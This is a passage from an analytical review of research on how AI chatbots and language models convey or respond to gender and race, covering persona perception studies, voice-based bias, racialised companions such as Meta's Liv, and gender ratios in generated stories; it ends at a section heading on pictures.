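The ratings followed the instructions, but over a much narrower range. On average, participants rated an agent told to be "very feminine" as only a little more than slightly feminine. This could mean that the models' language was restrained, that participants disagreed, or that some were reluctant to call a chatbot very feminine. Participants did disagree, as ratings at each level had a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.5 points.

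Agents instructed to be "neither masculine nor feminine" got an average rating of 2.73, on the masculine side of the midpoint of 3. The standard error was 0.05, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, and the median rating was exactly 3. Women rated these agents slightly more masculine than men did.

The rating of 2.73 shows how people perceived the models' attempts at neutrality, not how masculine the models seem by default. These models received a description of the whole scale and an instruction to write at level 3, whereas an ordinary assistant gets no instruction about gender. Fadaei and colleagues make this point themselves.

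The set-up differed from ordinary use in other ways. The agents were told to chat casually, without emojis, in messages of at most 200 characters, which is quite unlike how these models usually write. Participants knew from the start that they had to judge gender, and they could compare each agent with the others they had met. Researchers would need to include chats with no gender instruction to get a baseline.

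The participants' explanations give some idea of which cues they used. Agents with feminine instructions wrote longer replies, with interjections like "aww" and endearments like "sweetie" and "darling". Some participants found this warm and cheerful, while others found it annoying. Agents with masculine instructions wrote shorter, more direct replies. Participants found these "logical" or "to the point" but also "blunt" or "rude", and one called a Mistral agent a "gym bro".

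The topic of a conversation could outweigh the agent's style. One participant rated a "very feminine" agent as slightly masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts and so sounded "like my husband or brother". Agents with masculine instructions also seemed most masculine when the topic was sports and least when it was relationships. Some participants doubted their own reasoning. One who had treated football as a masculine cue added that she had watched a game the day before, "and I'm a woman". The researchers did not count how often people relied on each cue, so these quotations are illustrations and don't establish whether "sweetie" mattered more than message length.

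The slight masculine lean fits earlier findings about agents without a stated gender. In *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female*, Wong and Kim (2023) found that people tended to see ChatGPT as male, but that the result reversed when they highlighted its ability to give emotional support. Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan cite Han and colleagues, whose participants also tended to see a chatbot with no gender cues as male, but saw it as roughly neutral when it had a nursing role.

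People usually take ChatGPT for male, though this depends on what they think it is for, and they can do so without any masculine wording. *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* cites research, mostly Western and in English, showing that people tend to assume a character of unknown gender is a man. If users make the same assumption about an agent, many would still think of it as "he" even if a developer removed every emergent marker from its text.

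### Replies that change with the user's apparent gender

Users reveal signs of their gender, and a model's output can change in response. Voice is the hardest of these signs to hide. In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that process speech directly instead of transcribing it first. They used 1,370 clips, matching each male speaker with a female speaker who said the same words and had a similar age and accent. They asked each model which of two terms better described the speaker, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant", or "logical" or "emotional".

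Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most biased. The odds that it picked the stereotypically male job were about 1.9 times as high for a man's voice as for a woman's, and the ratio for adjectives was about 1.4. When the researchers gave it a transcript of the same speech instead, with a typically male or female name in front, the ratio for jobs fell to about 1.3.

Three of the eight models showed no significant bias. Two of them, Llama-Omni and Voxtral, could hardly tell men's voices from women's, so they had little basis for treating speakers differently by gender. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the speaker's gender 99 per cent of the time.

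The forced choice probably exaggerates the problem. A model that must label a stranger either a lawyer or a legal assistant has almost no evidence except the voice, and the sensible answer is that there isn't enough information. But stereotypes also appeared when the researchers played a man's and a woman's clip together and asked for short profiles of both. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured "authoritative" and "analytical" for the men and "engaging" and "collaborative" for the women. The clips were recordings of everyday speech, not real requests, so the study doesn't show how often a woman who asks aloud for career advice gets a different answer than a man would.

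A system that translates spoken English into a language with gendered forms has to decide on the speaker's gender. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) found that such systems use the sound of the voice mainly through words like "I", which refer to the speaker. The voice mattered more for feminine translations than for masculine ones, which depended more on the model's built-in bias. Masculine forms were therefore closer to the default, and it took evidence from the voice for the system to produce feminine ones.

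In writing tasks, the user's style may matter more than the user's name. For *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 write two versions of each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version added features that linguists associate with women: hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" in place of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other version removed them.

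The researchers gave both versions to GPT-4 and to smaller models from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The replies to the woman-associated version tended to be less formal and easier to read, with shorter words. The effect was clearest for emails and job applications, and weakest for resignation letters, of which there were only 27. The replies did not differ significantly in politeness or assertiveness.

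To test whether the models simply matched the style of the request, Van Koevering and Field checked how well a property of the request, such as its readability, predicted the same property of the reply. It explained at most about a third of the variation, and usually much less. Van Koevering repeats this figure in Human Resources Director's *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (2026) as the most that such matching could explain.

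This doesn't quite settle the matter, because such a comparison misses some ways a model can respond to a chatty request. In the paper's example, the model answers a direct request with only an email. It answers "Let's compose an email together" with "I'd be happy to help you" and some explanation before the draft. If the measurements included such preambles, the reply would score as less formal even if the email itself were just as formal.

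It is also unclear how much this has to do with gender. Adding a man's or woman's name to the request had virtually no effect. Van Koevering and Field found that one of the models encodes names and gendered style in nearly the same internal places, and suggest that models may use style as a proxy for gender. But if the models were reacting to gender, the names should have mattered too. A simpler explanation is that they react to style, in which case a man who hedges would get the same plain email as a woman who does.

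Women would still get plainer drafts on average if they hedge more than men do. But the gap is probably smaller in real use than in the experiment, which used GPT-4 to add features such as hedges and tag questions to requests. Only about 5 per cent of real requests in the collection the researchers drew on contain hedges, and fewer than 1 per cent contain tag questions. Plainer, more readable emails are also not necessarily worse.

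OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT also found that names have little effect, though in one case ChatGPT took "ECE" to mean early childhood education for a user called Ashley and electrical and computer engineering for one called Anthony. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT has much less gender bias than all of us* reports that such replies were rare and that the bias was strongest in creative tasks and in older versions.

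*Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026) examined prompts that men and women wrote to request code. Women used the indirect "can you" more often, but code quality did not differ by gender or by how directly people asked. This is consistent with the finding about emails, since tone matters much less in a program than in a letter to one's boss.

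## Race and ethnicity in AI personas

An agent's name, face, accent, dialect and self-description can suggest an ethnicity, as can the foods or holidays it mentions.

Designers can easily change a persona's face, but users don't recognize every ethnicity equally well. VentureBeat's *How PullString's Jessie Humani bot went from being white to a woman* describes a bot that launched as a white woman with straight reddish-brown hair and later became a racially ambiguous woman with curly hair, hoop earrings and a nose ring. *Recognizing and Relating to the Race/Ethnicity and Gender of Animated Pedagogical Agents* (Zhao, Mayer and colleagues, 2023) reports that people who watched short clips of animated teachers identified the Black and White ones very accurately, but the Asian, Indian and Hispanic ones less accurately.

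Names are also limited as markers of ethnicity. Liao (2021), in *Design and Evaluation of a Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support*, gave counselling chatbots names such as Ebony for a Black woman and Antonio for a Hispanic man. No single name could represent every Asian group, so Liao called the two Asian personas Jenny and David, and only their pictures marked them as Asian.

A persona's accent may affect users more than its face does. Marino recounts an experiment in which Clifford Nass and Scott Brave paired photographs of spokespeople with recorded product descriptions, sometimes with a face and accent that suggested different origins. Participants identified more with speakers who shared their accent, but the race of the face seemed to make no difference. They also wanted the product more when face and voice matched. The voices were recordings of people, so the result may not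 apply to synthetic voices. If it does, a developer who changes only the avatar leaves the accent, the stronger ethnic marker, unchanged.

### Whiteness as the default

Cave and Dihal argue that, in the English-speaking West, intelligent machines are mostly presented as White. (They use "White" for the ethnicity and "white" for the colour.) Their argument also covers machines without bodies, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which had a White voice actor.

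Some of their evidence is thin. When they searched Google Images for "artificial intelligence", they could assign a race to only a few of the results. Two pictures showed White human hands, and two showed white robots that "could thus be read as White". The robots are weak evidence, since white is a common color for machines, including kitchen appliances. A search for "artificial intelligence robot" gave a clearer majority of images that could be read as White.

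*Types of Embodiment* counted chatbot avatars in an English-language directory. Of 531 female human avatars, 470 (about 88 per cent) had Caucasian features and 29 were clearly meant to look Asian. Most were probably made for North American or European markets, so the figure does not describe chatbots worldwide. But it fits poorly with Marino's claim that chatbots with faces often look like members of an exotic minority while writing standard middle-class English. Marino's main example is A.L.I.C.E., a prize-winning chatbot whose avatar looked to Marino like an Asian woman or a Pacific Islander, but a few such examples cannot show what is typical.

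Cave and Dihal offer three explanations for the pattern:

1. Mostly White designers produce what seems normal to them, without thinking of it as a race.
2. Western culture has long associated intelligence, professional work and power with White people, so a machine with those qualities seems White as well.
3. White robot servants let a White audience imagine a life of leisure without the people of colour who now do much of the work.

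They consider the first explanation insufficient, because White writers have often given aliens the features of other races. Ming the Merciless, the villain of *Flash Gordon*, is an East Asian stereotype. This is a good objection, since it shows that White creators don't simply make every humanoid White. The problem with the other two explanations is that together they fit almost any White robot. One covers clever or powerful machines and the other covers machines that do menial work, so a robot's whiteness is little evidence for either.

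Cave and Dihal write about how people picture and present AI, and mathematics does not determine choices such as a robot's colour. Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) therefore misses their point when it rejects their whole argument on the grounds that the essence of AI is the automation of mathematics and logic.

Shelley Park replied more sympathetically in *More than Skin Deep* (2021), arguing that more diverse staff and actors would not be enough, because a story can take a White point of view whoever appears in it. Cave and Dihal developed this idea in *Race and AI*, arguing that portrayals of AI can vary without being diverse, since White-looking machines get a broad range of roles and people of colour get a few stereotyped ones.

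The harms that Cave and Dihal suggest are also mostly untested. Portrayals of AI as White might discourage people of colour from working in the field, or make employers less likely to hire them. They might lead people to trust a White-seeming machine over a person of colour, or draw public attention to the jobs of White professionals and away from people whom automation affects more. Cave and Dihal say these possibilities need further investigation.

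A language model can have a default identity without a face or voice, and Tan and Lee (2025), in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, looked for one. They had five models reply as a character called Blake in 100 invented situations, such as a manager answering an employee who wants to present a project. Some prompts gave no demographic details, and others stated, for example, the characters' races. Software turned each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and Tan and Lee calculated how far apart the two replies were:

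distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The distance is between a, the list for the reply with the demographic detail, and b, the list for the reply without it. A distance of 0 means the detail made no measurable difference. Tan and Lee treated the identities that changed the replies least as the models' default, and concluded that this default was a middle-aged, native-born Caucasian man.

This is close to Cave and Dihal's idea. Writers seldom mention that a character is White, so a model may learn that the word adds little. But the small distance does not show that the ordinary reply sounds White, because no readers judged Blake's race. The models were also small and dated from 2024.

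### How people react to an agent's race

Experiments on whether people treat agents differently by race have had mixed results. Cave and Dihal cite a study by Strait and colleagues of online comments on videos of three female androids. The Black and Asian androids each drew more than twice as many dehumanizing comments as the White one. Cave and Dihal also cite video game experiments in which players had to shoot only armed targets. Players showed a bias against robots coloured to look Black that was similar to their bias against Black people.

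In a negotiation experiment, however, people were more satisfied with a chatbot when it had a Black avatar than when the same bot looked White or Asian, according to GW Today's *In Interactions with AI, Does Race Matter?* (2023). They also rated the Black avatar highest for competence and humanness, according to Gies College of Business' *Gies research reveals AI chatbots influence racial stereotypes* (2023). The setting may explain the difference, since online commenters can say anything about a robot in a video, whereas the negotiators had to deal with the bot before rating it. Low expectations could also have raised the Black avatar's ratings, in which case those ratings would themselves depend on a stereotype.

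Several researchers have asked whether people prefer an agent of their own race. Liao and colleagues found that matching a counselling chatbot's race to the user's affected how people responded to it, but Liao's later dissertation, with nearly twice as many participants (406), complicates that result.

The chatbot had eight human personas, a man and a woman for each of four groups (White, Black, Asian and Hispanic), plus a robot called Robbie. The personas differed only in name and picture, and all followed the same script, based on a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change. Liao randomly assigned participants a persona of their own race, one of another race, or Robbie.

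Matching the persona's race to the participant's made no significant difference across all 406 people. It did among the 165 White participants, who felt closer to a White persona than to one of another race (3.47 against 3.22) and were slightly more interested in continuing (64.9 against 61.5 out of 100). But they felt less comfortable disclosing things to the White persona (3.78 against 3.93). Liao suggests that people worry more about being judged by someone like themselves.

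This result is tentative. Liao found it by splitting the sample after the overall comparison had shown no difference. For White participants, "same race" always meant Molly or Jake, so the appeal of those two pictures, rather than shared race, may explain the result. The published test statistics also imply more than 216 participants, but the group had only 165.

When Liao let participants pick personas for a future chatbot, they tended to pick their own race. This tendency was strongest among Black participants, who chose Ebony seven times as often as chance would predict. Yet the results for matching were inconclusive among Black participants, who numbered only 93. Preferring a picture in a menu may not make much difference once everyone gets the same scripted conversation.

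### Liv and an earlier Caribbean chatbot

In September 2023 Meta introduced AI-powered profiles on Instagram and Facebook. One of them, Liv, called itself a "proud Black queer momma of two". *Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Liv described celebrating Juneteenth, which marks the end of slavery in the United States, and Kwanzaa, an African American cultural festival. Liv also mentioned its mother's collard greens and fried chicken. The profiles went viral in 2025, and Meta shut them down.

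Critics called Liv a caricature of Black culture, and a headline from the broadcaster NPR used the phrase "digital blackface". Meta could have fixed the caricature by giving Liv more interests than a few holidays and dishes. However, "blackface" refers to shows in which White performers played Black characters, so the phrase also implies an objection to a company performing a Black identity at all, which better writing would not have resolved.

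Meta published the profile, so Liv's race was a chosen marker. Wang and colleagues do not say whether Meta's staff or a language model wrote the lines about food and holidays. If staff wrote them, an editor could have cut them. If a model wrote them, they were emergent markers that followed from the chosen one, and other personas with the same label might well produce similar lines.

A chatbot called A.N.A.C.A.O.N.A. had run into similar trouble two decades earlier. According to Marino, the anthropologist Maximilian Forte built it to answer questions about the Indigenous peoples of the Caribbean and named it after a queen of one of those peoples, the Taíno. By May 2003, more than 1,000 users had asked it over 37,000 questions. Critics objected mainly to its face. Forte replied on his website that the project could afford only generic free faces and that the bot did not represent any Indigenous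 people. He eventually took the bot offline.

A text-only bot that taught the Mohawk language largely escaped such attacks, and Marino attributes this to its lack of a face. That may be right, but a language tutor also has fewer occasions to make claims about what a people is like. Liv described its food and holidays in text, so removing its picture would not have solved its problem.

### Companions with a stated race

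Wang and colleagues tested how models behave when given a race but no instruction to act stereotypically. They told three models, GPT-5-nano, Ministral-14B and Qwen 3.5-9B, to answer as a person of a given race, gender, income and age. Combining five races, two genders, three income levels and ten age groups produced 300 personas. Each model answered two psychological questionnaires three times as each persona, for a total of 5,400 completed questionnaires.

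The first questionnaire measures aggression with 29 statements, such as "If somebody hits me, I hit back." The second measures submissiveness with 16, such as "I do what is expected of me even when I don't want to." Each answer is worth one to five points, so aggression scores run from 29 to 145 and submissiveness scores from 16 to 80.

This table shows how many points male personas of each race scored above or below otherwise identical White men. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

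| Race | GPT-5-nano: aggression | GPT-5-nano: submissiveness | Ministral: aggression | Ministral: submissiveness | Qwen: aggression | Qwen: submissiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | −10.3 | +5.9 | +9.2 | +11.8 | (+1.5) | +5.0 |
| Black | (+1.1) | (−0.8) | +21.3 | +3.4 | +7.7 | (−0.2) |
| Hispanic | (−0.2) | (+0.8) | +24.6 | +7.9 | +9.5 | +3.5 |
| Indigenous | (+3.0) | (+0.2) | +32.5 | +7.2 | +10.3 | +3.3 |

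Asian men scored as more submissive than White men in all three models. The difference was about a third of a point per statement in GPT-5-nano and Qwen, and about three quarters of a point in Ministral. Wang and colleagues think the association is so deeply embedded in the training text that it survives each developer's efforts to remove it. The stereotype they cite is mainly about Asian women, but the gap was no larger for women than for men. Asian women scored 3.8, 10.2 and 4.9 points higher than White women in the three models.

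Racial and ethnic differences in aggression scores were much less consistent across models. Ministral's Black, Hispanic and Indigenous personas scored far higher than its White ones, whereas GPT-5-nano showed no reliable difference. Much of Ministral's gap came from the low scores of its White personas, which averaged 76, compared with 97 in GPT-5-nano and 94 in Qwen. Indigenous personas averaged between 103 and 108 in all three models.

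Income affected scores in every model. Poorer personas scored as both more aggressive and more submissive than middle-income ones. In GPT-5-nano, low income added 13 points to aggression, more than any race did. Wang and colleagues suspect that its developer had specifically reduced racial differences without addressing stereotypes about class.

It is odd for the same people to be both more aggressive and more submissive. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a general picture of low status. A more mundane possibility is that the model agrees more readily with unflattering statements when it plays a poor or non-White person. This would raise both scores, because agreeing raises the score on every statement about submissiveness and on all but two of those about aggression. The model would still be biased, but about how such people fill in forms or how many faults they have, rather than about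 aggression in particular. Readier agreement cannot explain the results for GPT-5-nano's Asian men, whose aggression score fell while their submissiveness score rose.

### From questionnaires to conversation

An AI companion that selects "I hit back" on a questionnaire won't necessarily be aggressive when a user wants to talk about a bad day. Wang and colleagues did not measure aggression or submissiveness in conversation, but their pilot study offers limited evidence. Participants first role-played ordinary scenes with a chatbot, such as meeting at a party. The conversations were mundane and race made little difference, so the researchers had participants ask questions adapted from the questionnaires, such as "Would you resort to violence to protect your rights?"

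This suggests that the questionnaires exaggerate how different the personas would seem in everyday use. The pilot was informal, though, and small differences could still add up over months with an AI companion. A proper test would have the personas hold many ordinary conversations and ask raters to score each persona without knowing its race.

For the main interviews, the researchers recruited 12 people in the United States who had used AI companions. Five were Asian, five were Black (one of whom was also White), one was White and one was Hispanic. None was Indigenous, although Indigenous men had the highest aggression scores in all three models.

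Participants chose a name, race and gender for a companion and talked to two versions of it, both running on GPT-5-nano. Chatbot A had instructions to play the chosen race and bring it up naturally, while Chatbot B had instructions that it had no race and must not imply one. Participants did not know which version they were using.

Nearly all participants preferred Chatbot B. Chatbot A produced lines like "Growing up as an Asian woman, I've learned to balance gratitude with boundaries", and one participant called its references to race "forced". Yet some thought Chatbot B played the chosen race better, even though it was instructed not to play one. The race they had picked was displayed next to the chat, and this label was apparently enough to make them perceive that race in the replies. Users can therefore attribute a race to an agent even when its language contains no ethnic markers.

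Some participants still wanted a companion's race to make a difference. One expected it to show in "certain sports or some certain foods", and another wanted some subtle cultural alignment. Some had stereotypes of their own. A participant who had made a Black companion complained that it was undermining the way Black people "always want to defend themselves", and another said that the Asians they had met were polite and did not share their thoughts. A company guided only by user satisfaction could end up supplying such stereotypes on request.

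Chatbot A was also rather easy to dislike because its instructions required it to mention race. People interviewed found this clumsy, but the interviews did not include a version with a particular background that came up only when relevant. Most participants had never given a companion a race before the study, so demand for such personas may be modest.

### Sameness or difference

An agent that behaves the same whatever race a user gives it avoids stereotypes, but it may also erase real cultural differences. Its default speech and habits will probably be those of the majority. An agent that varies its behaviour with the assigned race can seem more familiar to users, but it has to rely on some idea of what members of a group are like.

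The second approach can go badly when agents imitate dialect. Wang and colleagues summarize a 2025 study in which Basoah and colleagues tested agents that used queer slang or African American English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Speakers of African American English preferred an agent that used standard American English. Participants from both groups called the adapted agents "unnatural" and "a mockery".

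The word "unnatural" suggests that the imitation was poor, which a better model might fix. But people may also resent a company's product for talking like them even if the imitation is accurate, as they might resent a stranger who suddenly adopted their accent. The two explanations lead to different advice, and testing a convincing imitation would help separate them.

Speaking a dialect is also different from understanding it. Cave and Dihal repeat a story about a former Apple employee who worked on speech recognition for Siri. While the team was working on Australian, Singaporean and Indian English, the employee asked about African American English. The boss replied that "Apple products are for the premium market." Cave and Dihal use the story to illustrate how assistants come to seem White, but it concerns whose speech Siri understands, not how Siri talks. Someone who would hate to hear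 Siri imitate their dialect may still want Siri to understand it.

Some developers deliberately choose a White-sounding voice. Cave and Dihal mention a Black computer scientist who gave an app such a voice so as not to "create friction". In BBC Science Focus' *Racial inequality exacerbated by 'white AI'*, Dihal says that people have dismissed Black dialects as too controversial or outside the target market. Basoah and colleagues' results suggest that at least the worry about controversy had some basis.

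Personas can also overstate ethnicity when they write in standard English. Venkit and colleagues asked language models to answer as people with particular demographic characteristics, and compared the answers with those of similar real people. Penn State reports that a persona of a 50-year-old African American woman talked about gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. Asian personas, according to Wang and colleagues, relied on words such as "immigrant" and "kimchi". The problem is that the personas brought up such things more than the real people did, even though none of the references is insulting and many real people do like gospel music.

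The prompts probably explain part of the stereotyping. A model given only a person's age, race and gender has little else to build a character from, whereas a real person can talk about their job, family or health. A fuller description might produce a less stereotyped persona, though the model would still have to invent whatever the description left out.

Avoiding the subject of race also causes problems. In *Let's Talk About Race*, Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor (2018) attributed chatbots' difficulty with conversations about race to biased databases, a focus on syntax and the opacity of deep learning. They wanted chatbots that could handle such conversations. Chatbot B has no ethnicity, so its rule of politely declining to state one is reasonable, but an agent also has to cope when users want to talk about their own.

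The research on personas comes largely from the United States. Wang and colleagues used American census categories, which group people from China and Laos together as Asian, and they warn that a model might portray Hispanic people differently in Spanish. They also cite a study in which AI writing suggestions pushed Indian participants towards Western styles and removed some of the nuance from how they expressed their culture. That tool had no persona or stated race, so an agent can reduce cultural differences even without them.

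## Characters in generated stories and pictures

The companions that Wang and colleagues tested were assigned a race, but when a user asks for a story about a nurse or a lawyer without specifying the character's gender or ethnicity, the model has to supply them. A language model often does this by picking a name, and then uses pronouns that match. If Sarah is ten times as likely as James after "The nurse's name was", most of the nurses in the model's stories will be women, although no single story will look odd.

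A language model can leave a nurse's gender unspecified by writing "the nurse" throughout a story. An image generator cannot do this as easily, because a photorealistic nurse usually has a face, and most viewers will see it as a man's or a woman's.

Composition is the share of each group among the people a model generates when the prompt leaves identity open. For example, nearly all of a model's nurses might be women. Portrayal is how the model describes a person whose group the prompt has stated. If a user asks for a male nurse, the model might have him apologize for his job.

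### Stories about people at work

In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for the opening of a story. The prompt gave the main character's occupation and asked for a full name. Each model wrote 75 stories for each of 106 occupations, always in a new conversation. Software then inferred each character's gender from the name, correctly in 98.8 per cent of the 3,000 stories the researchers checked by hand.

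Across the ten models, at least 80 per cent of the characters were female in 35 occupations and male in only five. Even lawyers were mostly women. In the median occupation, every model made fewer than 20 per cent of the characters male, compared with 47 per cent in American labour statistics.

Chen and colleagues compared the stories with those statistics, and also with an older survey in which people rated how male or female each occupation seemed. They used two measures, which an invented example makes easier to follow:

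| Occupation | Men in the benchmark | Men in the stories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 10% | 2% | −8 points |
| Lawyer | 60% | 20% | −40 points |
| Carpenter | 95% | 60% | −35 points |

The average deviation is the mean of the differences, here about −28 points, so the stories contain far too few men by this benchmark. (Overshoots and undershoots cancel out, so an average of zero would not prove a good match.) The rank correlation, Kendall's tau, ignores the size of the shares and compares only their order:

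tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

In both columns, nurses have the smallest share of men and carpenters the largest, so all three pairs of occupations are in the same order and tau is 1. A model can therefore write a far higher share of women than the benchmark has and still keep the occupations in the same order.

The real results followed the same pattern, but less strongly. Average deviations from the labour statistics ranged from −14 to −29 points. Tau ranged from 0.34 to 0.66 for the labour statistics and from 0.46 to 0.74 for the stereotype ratings, and it was higher for the ratings in all ten models. The models wrote more women, but the order of the jobs still followed the stereotypes, which is what the paper's title refers to.

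The gap between the two correlations is fairly small, though. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, tau was 0.64 for the ratings and 0.54 for the statistics. Ignoring ties, this means its stories ordered about 82 per cent of occupation pairs the same way as the ratings and about 77 per cent the same way as the statistics. Some of the gap could also come from broad categories in the labour statistics, which make a close match harder. For example, the statistics combine writers and authors, while the survey rated them separately. There is good evidence that the order is stereotyped, but it is less certain that it follows stereotypes rather than the real workforce, since the ratings and the statistics put occupations in similar orders.

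### Why so many women?

Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the surplus of women, perhaps because developers were trying to correct an older bias towards men. They gave the same task to GPT-2 XL, a model from before such training was common, and 82 per cent of its protagonists were male. This gives their explanation some support, but GPT-2 XL also dates from 2019, is much smaller than GPT-4o and was trained on different text, any of which could explain the difference.

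A better test compares versions of the same model from different stages of training. The Allen Institute for AI publishes a version of its OLMo 3 model from each stage, and *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) used four of them to write about workers in 15 occupations. The base model was trained only to predict text. The later versions were also trained, in successive stages, to imitate example answers, to favour the better of two answers, and to earn rewards on tasks that a program can check.

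After these three stages, the odds of a female character were 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times those in the base model. Odds 3.14 times as high would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 76 per cent. In a preliminary check of 84 occupations, the base model already wrote a higher share of women than in the labour statistics for nearly all of them. Post-training therefore seems to have strengthened an existing lean towards women in OLMo 3. The occupations also kept their stereotyped order, with secretaries the most likely to be women and carpenters the least.

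Even this comparison is imperfect, because the base model can't follow instructions and so got a differently worded prompt, which may account for part of the first jump. The later stages shared a prompt, but their estimates overlap so much that the steady rise from 2.31 to 3.14 could be partly due to chance. The training examples didn't explain the change either. Female words were only 7.7 per cent more common in them than male words, and most of the occupations appeared mainly with men.

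Models may also write many female characters because they reuse certain names. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) found that in the most repetitive models, the top name could appear 30 to 75 times in 200 stories. Elara is a well-known example of an overused name. A model that often uses it will write many women regardless of what it has learned about jobs, though this would not explain why carpenters in the stories are still male.

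How users ask for stories also affects the characters they get. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025) had three models of about the same age as Chen's write 24 stories per request, and only 51.5 per cent of the characters were women. A model writing its tenth story has the previous nine in its context and can vary the cast, whereas 75 separate conversations may produce the same likely character 75 times. The prompt also asked the models to give each character a gender and an ethnicity, which probably encouraged variety.

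### The ethnicity of invented people

In the same stories, Dimgba and colleagues found too many characters of Asian or Pacific descent and too few of African or Hispanic descent. "Too many" here means more than a quarter, because they set equal shares for four groups as the target. The Asian and Pacific group also included people from the Middle East, so it covered well over half of the world's population. Against a global benchmark, the same stories might have had too few Asian characters. (The choice of comparator is a problem for all such studies.)

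When nobody mentions ethnicity, characters can instead default to white. Several professional writers who helped develop the storytelling tool described in *Fabula* (2026) complained of this. One had deliberately avoided describing a character, but said the model "really wanted it to be" a white man in his forties. These are the writers' impressions rather than counts. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), which also used prompts without identity terms, reported that language models left out, subordinated or stereotyped every minority group it studied.

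Models also invent people outside fiction, such as authors for academic papers that don't exist. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) compared these names with those in a large collection of real papers and called the bias modest overall. English and other Western names were 1.5 to 1.6 times as common among the invented authors as among the real ones, but Korean and Japanese names were over-represented by similar amounts.

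### Animals

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, studied gender in stories about animals because developers may have tuned their models for stories about doctors and nurses, but probably not for stories about animals. They had six models continue a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a kitchen. Across 23,800 stories about seven kinds of animal, the models used female pronouns for 2.2 per cent of the animals, more than half of them cats, and male pronouns for 40.6 per cent. In the rest, the models wrote "it" or repeated the animal's name.

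About 1,300 readers of the online magazine *The Pudding* had completed nearly the same story, but only with the river, so the fairest comparison uses the models' river stories:

| Writer | Male | Female | Neutral or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% |
| Six models, on average | 31.6% | 2.8% | 65.6% |

People's writing had about three male animals for every female one, and the models' writing had about eleven. Finkley and colleagues argue that gender-neutral language can make the imbalance worse, because it hides a bias that remains whenever a model does choose a gender.

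Neutrality certainly doesn't remove the bias, but this study can't show that it causes or worsens it, because the differences between models don't clearly support either claim. OLMo 3 was the most neutral of the six models, yet it had the lowest ratio of male to female animals, at under four to one. GPT-5.1 was the least neutral, and its ratio was about 36 to one. Mistral's model was very neutral but also had a very lopsided ratio.

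In Gadhia's study, OLMo 3 also overrepresented women compared with their share of the workforce, so a tendency to favour female characters in stories about jobs does not extend to animal characters.

### Personas from personality tests

Researchers sometimes ask a model to invent a population, for example to answer a survey. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) used 826 personality questionnaires that GPT-4o had filled in while simulating a group that was 79 per cent female. They gave the questionnaires, which did not mention gender or race, to five models and had them describe the person behind each one. The resulting personas bore little resemblance to the simulated group.

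| Model | Women | Men | Non-binary | Non-binary when "psychoticism" is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 9% | 3% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 45% | 29% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The personas were mostly white, educated Americans of about 30. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made over a third of them Asian but none Black.

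The last column shows the results after the researchers changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour. Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking this trait to being non-binary, and they worry that the models treat non-binary people as disordered. The personas also became almost entirely progressive in GPT-4o and more often had creative jobs, so the models may have been associating non-binary people with nonconformity rather than aggression, which is still a stereotype but a less sinister one.

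### When the prompt states the gender

In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) studied how ChatGPT portrays people of different genders by asking it for stories about everyday experiences, such as buying a car or applying for jobs. They used the same prompts for a man, a woman, a non-binary person and simply "a person", and collected 40 stories for each.

In ChatGPT's stories, the male characters tended to worry about unemployment and were sometimes providers for a family, while the women's stories were more about growth and discovery. The non-binary characters' problems were largely about being non-binary, and misgendering came up 13 times. One of these characters said "my car choice reflects my values of sustainability and innovation", which illustrates the stereotyping well because most people buying a car are thinking about the price. The most common description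 in all four groups was "resilient" or "resilience". In interviews with 25 people, non-binary and transgender participants found such responses condescending and stereotypical. The samples are small.

None of these portrayals is openly hostile, but *Marked Personas* (2023) warned that replacing negative words with positive ones doesn't remove a stereotype, since praise can also reduce people to their group. The writers studied in *Fabula* had a related problem. One could not get the tool to make a mother evil, and another wanted a sassy older Central Asian woman but kept getting a bland one.

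Gadhia and colleagues looked for subtler differences by measuring how much the content of stories varied. Post-training made stories about men more varied, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. Stories about women became only 0.27 standard deviations more varied after the first stage, and after the later stages they were not significantly more varied than in the base model. Occupation affected how favourably the stories presented people much more than gender did. In the base model, the gap between teachers and mechanics was about ten times the gap between women and men, which suggests that a class stereotype may deserve at least as much attention as gender stereotypes.

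### Pictures

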